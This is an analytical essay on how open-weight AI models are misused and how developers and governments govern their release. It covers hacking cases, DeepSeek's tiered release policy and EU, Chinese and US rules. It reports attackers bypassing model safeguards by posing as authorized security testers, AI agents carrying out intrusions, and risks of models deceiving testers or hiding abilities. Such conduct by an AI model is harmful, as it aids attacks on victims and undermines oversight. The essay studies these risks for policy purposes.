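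TeamT5 says that such groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving work to AI. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so other causes, such as new staff or new orders, may explain part of the increase. Some of the tasks were also easy without AI. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes QScan, a system that Chinese contractors built to scan networks on an industrial scale using conventional software. A list of 1,000 addresses is a small gain by comparison. Exploit code could matter more, but Bloomberg didn't report whether DeepSeek's code worked.

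TeamT5's researchers had seen no incident involving Kimi K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. This is weak evidence about K3's long-term risk, because its weights had been public for only about four weeks.

### A case with no identified model

In a larger attack in July 2026, AI agents broke into Taiwanese government systems over four days, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Some coverage, including CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, reports that the hackers used open-source AI models. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an attack occurred, but most of the details come from Dream, an Israeli security company.

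According to Lee, Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. Confusion about the model may come from the software used with it. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* explains that the attackers combined two open-source agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, but such programs can call closed models as well as open ones. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by claiming to run an authorized security test, which has also worked on Claude.

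TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* points out another weakness in Dream's report. The report's summary claims the attackers installed backdoors, but its detailed account says a login requirement blocked them. The attack is good evidence that AI agents can help compromise a government, but not that open weights made this possible.

### Military and propaganda uses

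In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on a downloaded copy. Outsiders learned of the system, ChatBIT, because the researchers described it in a public paper. Reuters could not confirm how capable it was. The researchers needed Llama's weights to adapt the model, but Chinese open-weight models were already available as substitutes.

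China's military has since turned to domestic models. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, cites procurement records that show growing adoption of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models, including for some intelligence work. Beihang University, which works with the military, has filed patents on using DeepSeek to improve decisions by drone swarms, though a patent doesn't prove that anyone has built the system. DeepSeek's MIT licence permits military use, so whether this counts as misuse depends on one's view of the Chinese military.

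Propaganda is another documented use. Leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe a DeepSeek-based system that builds psychological profiles and runs fake personalities aimed at people in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Remler also describes Green Cicada, a network of thousands of social media accounts aimed at Americans. The security firm CyberCX linked it to a researcher at Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Remler does not measure how many people these operations persuaded.

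### Incidents on closed services

The largest documented campaign used a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation in which Claude carried out much of the hacking under human supervision. The suspected Chinese state hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including banks, technology companies and government agencies, and broke into several, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Unlike the Zhuhai hacker's agent, Claude contributed to successful intrusions.

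The two records may differ partly because Claude was better at such work than the open models available then. They also differ because Anthropic could see the operation on its own service, whereas nobody would have had the same view of a private copy of an open model.

Security firms, as well as closed developers, uncover misuse of closed models. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. Another security firm, CyCraft, discovered that a small seller of hacking tools had consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. NDTV reports that the evidence was a publicly accessible drive containing thousands of the seller's screenshots. The table compares how the main cyber and propaganda cases were discovered.

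| Case | Model | Where it ran | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hugging Face's service | CERT-UA examined phishing emails |
| Zhuhai hacker, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's service | The agent accidentally exposed its operator's files |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5, 2026 | DeepSeek, "likely" in one case | Not stated | TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs |
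| GoLaxy | DeepSeek | Not stated | Someone leaked company files |
| Taiwanese government, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Dream recovered an archive of the operation |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Anthropic's service | Anthropic reported it |
| Slime22 | Claude | Anthropic's service | TeamT5 investigated the intrusion |

### What the record can miss

None of the cyberattacks in the table is confirmed to have involved a private copy of a model. Attackers may rarely use one, since a large model needs expensive hardware and online services are cheap. Remler suggests that Chinese propagandists used American services, even though open models were available, because the services were free and easy to use. Alternatively, attackers may often use private copies but leave no trace that identifies the model. The current evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

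Misuse of an open-weight model through a host is different because the host can keep records. DeepSeek could have examined the Zhuhai hacker's requests, just as OpenAI examined the Codex account. Lee complains that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products. A developer could choose to report such use without withholding any weights.

Counts of published cases can mislead if some kinds of misuse are more likely to become public than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all serious misuse of closed models becomes public, but only one case in twenty involving private copies does. Ten published cases involving closed models would then suggest about 20 actual cases, and so would a single published case involving a private copy. If 20 attackers used private copies, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the cases became public. There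 would also be no published cases if nobody had misused a private copy.

Victims can notice an attack even when the model's developer cannot. Hospital staff will notice if their computers stop working, whatever model the attacker used. The record of misuse is therefore better evidence that open models have not caused an obvious catastrophe than that they rarely help with smaller crimes. It provides the least evidence about whether a model saved an attacker a few hours, because the victim may see no sign of that help.

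### Evidence and projection

The evidence of harm is strongest for abusive imagery, because investigators have found both the images and the modified models. It is also well established that attackers use open-weight models for parts of cyberattacks, but the effect on the number and success of attacks is not. In December 2025, Transformer could cite few concrete examples of DeepSeek models causing serious harm. The 2026 cases add examples of use but don't show a major attack that would have failed without open weights.

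Fears of large, fully automated attacks by open models still rest mostly on capability tests, such as Kimi K3's single success on a simulated network. Concern about biological risk relies even more on projection. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, against a human average of 22.6%, and concludes that the model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures better than trained virologists. But this was a written test, and none of the incident reports above describes a biological attack.

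Better records could reduce the uncertainty. Hosts such as DeepSeek and Hugging Face could publish how many accounts they close for misuse and what those users were trying to do. Police and security firms could note whether a suspect's machine held model weights, which version, and whether the model's output appeared in the attack. Hotlines that assess abusive images could record signs of the generator that produced them. Researchers would also need to compare attackers who use open models with similar attackers who don't, to find out whether the models increase the number of successful attacks.

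Researchers could use two separate lists of cases to estimate the total, including cases missing from both. If police recorded 40 cases involving private copies, security firms recorded 30, and 6 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Police and security firms are probably both more likely to record conspicuous attacks, so the true total could be higher.

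## How developers and governments decide what may be released

Developers mostly decide for themselves which weights to publish. DeepSeek's rules, published in December 2026, are strictest for models that match the best closed ones, but they depend on comparisons with rivals and on the company's own judgement. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful open models but doesn't require them to get permission before publishing. China has proposed limits on exporting such models.

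### Published safety tests

Outsiders can check a release decision only if the developer publishes the test results behind it. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found safety results for 31 of them. Only nine models had results published at or before launch.

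SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was a measurement or substantive finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. General statements that a model had gone through safety training did not count. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with general statements only.

The 3.6% figure depends partly on how companies name their products. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tests only the largest of a model's ten published sizes would score 10%, while one that publishes and tests a single model would score 100%. SemiAnalysis therefore warns against using the figures to rank companies by safety. SemiAnalysis also gives no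 comparable figure for American developers, and its total includes models from 2021 that could do much less harm than current ones.

The timing of the results is more worrying than the overall percentage. Of the 31 models with results, 22 had none until after launch. For an open-weight model, a bad result after launch comes too late to change the decision to release it. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. That finding applies to DeepSeek-V3.2 if it counts as a frontier model.

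A company may test its models without publishing the results. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for such risks. Cheng recounts in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！* (2026) that the company later commissioned an outside assessment of the August version of V4-Pro from Concordia AI. Concordia published the assessment on 25 November, more than three months after DeepSeek had released the weights.

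### DeepSeek's procedure

In December 2025, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public safety framework, according to a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk (Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*). DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its safety policy on 3 December 2026. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation here means using persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

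Chinese press reports and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe the procedure for publishing weights:

1. DeepSeek tests the model in each of the four areas. ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) lists tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards work. The company runs these tests without the filters of its online service.
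2. It compares the model in each area with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier models, the most capable models available through controlled services.
3. It assigns a tier in each area. A model is L1 if it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, L2 if it at least matches that model but remains below the frontier, and L3 if it reaches or passes the frontier.
4. At L1, DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessments. At L2, it must also compare the remaining risk with its red line (the most risk it will accept), reduce the risk and get approval from its ethics committee. IT之家 adds that it must consider releasing the model in stages.
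5. At L3, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless its analysis shows a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. It must record that margin internally.

If DeepSeek can't show such a margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer the model through its website and its API, which other companies' programs use. Exame (2026) points out that approval for the online service doesn't allow the company to publish the weights. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to an L3 model while keeping the weights private. Customers who need to keep data on their own machines would have to choose another developer's model.

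The policy also distinguishes between ability and inclination. Liu gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to. This distinction helps developers judge whether an unmodified model might act against its user's wishes. A lack of inclination is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because anyone with the weights can train the model to behave differently.

DeepSeek has not closed any particular model under the policy, and it says that it remains committed to open weights.

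### The procedure applied to an invented model

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model from 0 to 100 in each area, where a higher score means a greater ability to cause harm. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Frontier | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 65 | 68 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
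| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

The new model averages about 56, below the frontier's average of 70. Its biology score puts it at L3 in biology, even though a general ranking would make it look safe to publish.

DeepSeek then has to compare the remaining biological risk with its red line. Suppose its experts set the line at 75 on the same scale, 7 points above the model's score of 68. If the tests could be wrong by 10 points, the true score could be as high as 78, so a careful committee would refuse to publish the weights.

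The company could still offer the model online with a filter for biology questions. It could also train a new version without the dangerous material, test it again and publish that instead. Removing the knowledge from the finished model would be cheaper, but O'Brien and colleagues found that this was much easier to reverse than filtering the training data.

Choosing the red line is harder than this arithmetic suggests. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. Two groups of experts could look at the same test results and place the line differently.

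### Moving thresholds

A model can move from L3 to L1 without becoming safer. If rivals raised the best open biology score to 70 and the frontier score to 85, DeepSeek's model would still score 68 but would count as L1 in biology. It would still need the committee's approval because it would be L2 for cyberattacks. If the best open model also passed 70 on cyberattacks, DeepSeek could publish its model without that approval.

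This makes some sense as a measure of marginal risk, because attackers could already download a slightly more capable model. The reasoning is weaker if the rival's model was too dangerous to publish. If the best open model scored 80, a DeepSeek model at 79 would be L1 despite exceeding the company's red line of 75. DeepSeek says it won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, so it might still catch the problem in its L1 assessment. A safer rule would require a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed score, regardless of what rivals have published.

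Moonshot moved these thresholds a month before DeepSeek's policy appeared. It published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, according to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*. The research firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3.1 Pro above every other open-weight model in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 led it by only 3 percentage points on one important test. If DeepSeek used that test and Mythos 5 marked the frontier, 3 points would separate L1 from L3. A model slightly weaker than K3.1 Pro would then get the lightest review despite being nearly as capable as Mythos 5.

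The frontier is also difficult to measure from outside. Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so DeepSeek may have to rely on published scores for models like it. If DeepSeek overestimated the frontier, it could place a model in L2 that belonged in L3.

### A company judging itself

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. Most members know the model well, but all work for the company that wants to release it. Liu doubts that companies will always keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

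The rule for L3 is hard for outsiders to check because DeepSeek only has to record the safety margin internally. The company has promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. If those cards included the model's tier in each area, the reference models and the test results, outsiders could at least check whether DeepSeek had followed its own procedure. An assessment like Concordia's would also be more useful if it were published before the weights.

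### What other developers do

Other Chinese developers have mostly reduced risk by changing what goes into their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones.

Moonshot's results show that a model weakened by data filtering can still have more cyber ability than its predecessor. The company removed dangerous hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and estimated that this lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points. K3.1 Pro still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cybersecurity test, compared with 33 for its predecessor. If the 9.5-point estimate refers to the same test, the model would have scored about 90 without filtering, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot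 attributes the remaining improvement to better programming data.

Some of that improvement probably helps defenders, because Moonshot designed the model to find and repair flaws in code. Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but does not stop it. That conclusion fits the earlier doubts about filtering a subject that overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Artificial Analysis also found that K3.1 Pro refused none of its cybersecurity questions on safety grounds, whereas Alibaba's Qwen refused some.

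Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, as Willison noted at the time. Moonshot may have finished its own tests before making that promise, but outside researchers had less than two weeks to find a problem serious enough to change the decision.

Before releasing Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent removed material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing from the model's training data (The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*). Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, so the filter may also make the model less useful to defenders. Tencent had already published the weights of a Hy4 preview in late August. If it didn't filter the preview's training data in the same way, attackers can use that model instead.

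Alibaba has repeatedly changed its mind about releasing the weights of its flagship models. According to Willison, it decided in May not to release the weights of Qwen 3.7 Max, but by July it had decided to release those of Qwen 3.8 Max. It kept the weights of its next flagship private in the autumn, but TechNode reported in December that it had published a smaller Qwen4 model. Keeping a flagship's weights private reduces the chance of misuse and also brings customers to Alibaba's cloud, so it isn't clear from the decision alone which reason mattered more.

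When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November, it offered the model only as a service and said it would publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening". If this hardening mainly means training the model to refuse dangerous requests, it will protect ordinary users from accidents more than it will hinder attackers, who can remove the refusals.

Techzine's *Meta will not disclose high-risk and highly critical AI models* describes two categories in Meta's framework of February 2025, which does not depend on rivals in the same way as DeepSeek's tiers. A high-risk model makes a cyber, chemical or biological attack easier to carry out. A critical-risk model could lead to a catastrophe that nobody could prevent in the setting where the model is used. Meta says it will not publish a high-risk model until it has reduced the risk to a moderate level, and will stop developing a critical-risk model until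 it is less dangerous. Techzine's claim that Meta will "never" publish such models is therefore too strong.

Meta asks internal and external researchers to assign a model's risk category because it considers current tests too unreliable to use alone. Experts can consider dangers that tests miss, but relying on their judgment leaves outsiders with less evidence to challenge the decision.

Among the developers in the table, only OpenAI is known to have published a worst-case test, the one it ran on gpt-oss before release.

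| Developer and model | How it judged or reduced the risk | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, future models | Comparison with the best open and frontier models in four areas | Private at L3 unless DeepSeek records a safety margin |
| Meta, from February 2025 | Experts' judgement of the danger | Private until the risk is moderate |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Hostile fine-tuning and a fixed danger level | Published in August 2025 |
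| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removal of some hacking material | Published in November 2026 |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Only defensive cybersecurity material | Published in November 2026 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.4 | Further safety work | Private at launch |
| Alibaba, flagship Qwen of autumn 2026 | Reduced offensive ability | Private at launch |

Closed developers can also slow down before a model is finished. According to Liu, OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. A release policy cannot prevent accidents or theft during training, so developers of open models need rules for that stage too.

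### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats most open models more leniently than closed ones. A developer that publishes such a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models, such as DeepSeek's R1, into compliance.

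The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, roughly those that could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks, whether or not it publishes the weights.

Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below this limit. The Act also counts later training and the computing used to generate synthetic data, so the total may well be above 10²⁵. The European Commission can also classify a model below the limit as a systemic risk. Kimi K3 may not qualify for the exemption in any case, because its licence restricts large hosts.

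Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they publish a model. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model. Neither measure removes copies that people have already downloaded, and a foreign company with few European customers may not fear a fine. The law will probably have more influence on developers that want to sell in Europe.

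The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply. Under the code, developers of systemic-risk models are supposed to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. In July 2025, the French company Mistral, which publishes many open-weight models, said it would sign the code, while Meta refused. Signing commits Mistral to a process for models with systemic risk, but not to keeping any particular model closed.

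### China's framework and draft export ban

Chinese leaders became more confident after R1's success and encouraged local governments to use AI in important infrastructure, according to *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Binding Chinese rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users, not the abilities of the underlying models.

A national standards committee supervised by China's internet regulator published a new version of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026. It warns that models might gain access without permission, deceive their testers or hide their abilities. SemiAnalysis notes that the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on what a model can do. Developers can therefore use it as guidance, but it does not specify when they must keep weights private.

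The Commerce Ministry's draft of 16 October could go further. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the draft would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, including AI, chips and solar power. It would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The government could also restrict the use abroad of language models it considers "world-leading". The draft was still a proposal in mid-November.

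Ding and Anderson say the companies' reductions in their models' hacking ability followed the proposal, but the published draft is unlikely to have caused them. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro seven days after the draft appeared, and Tencent released Hy4 after nineteen. Filtering the data and training models of that size takes longer, so the companies must have started earlier. They may have known what the government was planning, or acted because of the summer's cyberattacks. Moonshot also published K3.1 Pro's weights worldwide after the draft appeared, so it evidently did not treat the draft as a ban.

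The government was still promoting open models in early November. At the World Internet Conference, Premier Li Qiang praised open source as a way to share the benefits of AI, and ministers from 20 countries agreed to work together on it. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher said at the same event that openness could make AI's safety problems worse and that the company was considering limits on some abilities. The government can promote open models and limit safety risks if it encourages most open releases and restricts only the most dangerous ones.

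ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* suggested in July that Beijing might give ministries access to a very capable model first and trusted companies later. An export ban would allow this, and would also let the government use a model for its own attacks while denying it to foreign defenders.

### The American debate

A ban on Chinese open models, which Americans debated in July 2026, would limit use in the United States but not publication in China. It might protect Americans from hidden flaws in those models but, as Amodei argued, would not stop attackers.

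Some proposals aim to make American open models more competitive instead. Willison discusses one from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who wants Congress to make clear that collecting training data is fair use under copyright law. Thompson would also forbid terms of service that ban distillation, at least when they apply to American companies. An American developer of open models could then train on answers from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models without breaking a contract.

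Hedlin also wants American open-weight developers to train on closed models' output, but he would have them pay for it. Thompson's plan would be cheaper for them and might reduce dependence on Chinese models. It would also make the abilities of the best closed models easier to copy, which could shorten the time defenders have to prepare. A government that adopted the plan would therefore have even more reason to require tests before release.

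### Export controls before publication

American export rules generally don't cover published information, so anyone may send weights abroad once they are public. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

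A government could close this gap by applying the control before publication. A developer would need a licence to upload a sufficiently dangerous model to a hub, because people in other countries could download it. Officials could examine test results while the developer still had the only copies. China's draft might work similarly if the government treated publishing weights as an export.

The main advantage of licensing is that a government could stop a release, whereas the EU can only act against the developer afterwards. The Indian Express notes that American and Chinese developers make the vast majority of models that could power agents able to break into computer systems by themselves. Few developers of such models could therefore avoid the controls if both governments required licences. If only one did, attackers could download the other country's models.

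Refusing an export licence for open weights would amount to forbidding their publication, because a developer can't keep weights inside one country once they are on a public hub. Domestic researchers and hospitals would lose access along with foreign attackers.

In the United States, such a rule might also violate the constitutional protection of free speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get a licence before publishing encryption software. A federal appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the case didn't settle the question. Weights may get less protection than source code, because people can't read them as an explanation of an idea.

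Export controls also serve national interests that can differ from safety. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, says the Chinese government increasingly regards AI's cyber abilities as strategic assets. An official who wants to keep an advantage over other countries might block a model that would mainly help foreign defenders, or approve one whose risks fall mostly on other countries.

A licence requirement would be easier to defend if it applied only to models that exceeded a fixed danger level when tested without safeguards. The law could also require the government to decide within a set time, such as 60 days, and to give its reasons. Most open models would then need no licence, and officials could not delay a release indefinitely. The rule would still depend on tests that can miss dangerous abilities.

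### An antitrust exemption for regular releases

A government could also reward developers for publishing weights, for example with a safe harbour from antitrust law, which normally forbids agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Companies that regularly published open-weight models could then cooperate in specified ways, such as sharing dangerous test results or agreeing to delay a risky release, without fear of prosecution.

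Each developer may publish a model because it expects a rival to do so. An agreement between two companies to wait would address this problem and give them time to warn hospitals or repair software. In return, the public would receive open models that researchers could study and businesses could run themselves.

However, requiring regular releases puts pressure on safety decisions. A company that had to publish new weights every six months could lose its legal protection by holding back a dangerous model. The government could avoid this by letting companies publish an older or smaller model instead. It might, for example, accept any useful model slightly weaker than the strongest open one, since releasing it would add little risk.

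But a model that adds little risk may also offer users little they can't already get. American companies could meet the requirement with models that nobody needed while keeping their best products private. The government would have to judge whether each model was useful enough, which is harder than checking a release date.

A joint decision by the largest developers to delay a model might prevent an attack, but it could also harm customers by keeping prices high. An antitrust exemption for such decisions would need to exclude agreements on prices and customers, require companies to report every delay to a regulator, and expire unless lawmakers renewed it. Even then, it would cover only developers subject to the antitrust law of the country that granted it, and a Chinese company could still publish a model similar to one that American companies had agreed to withhold.
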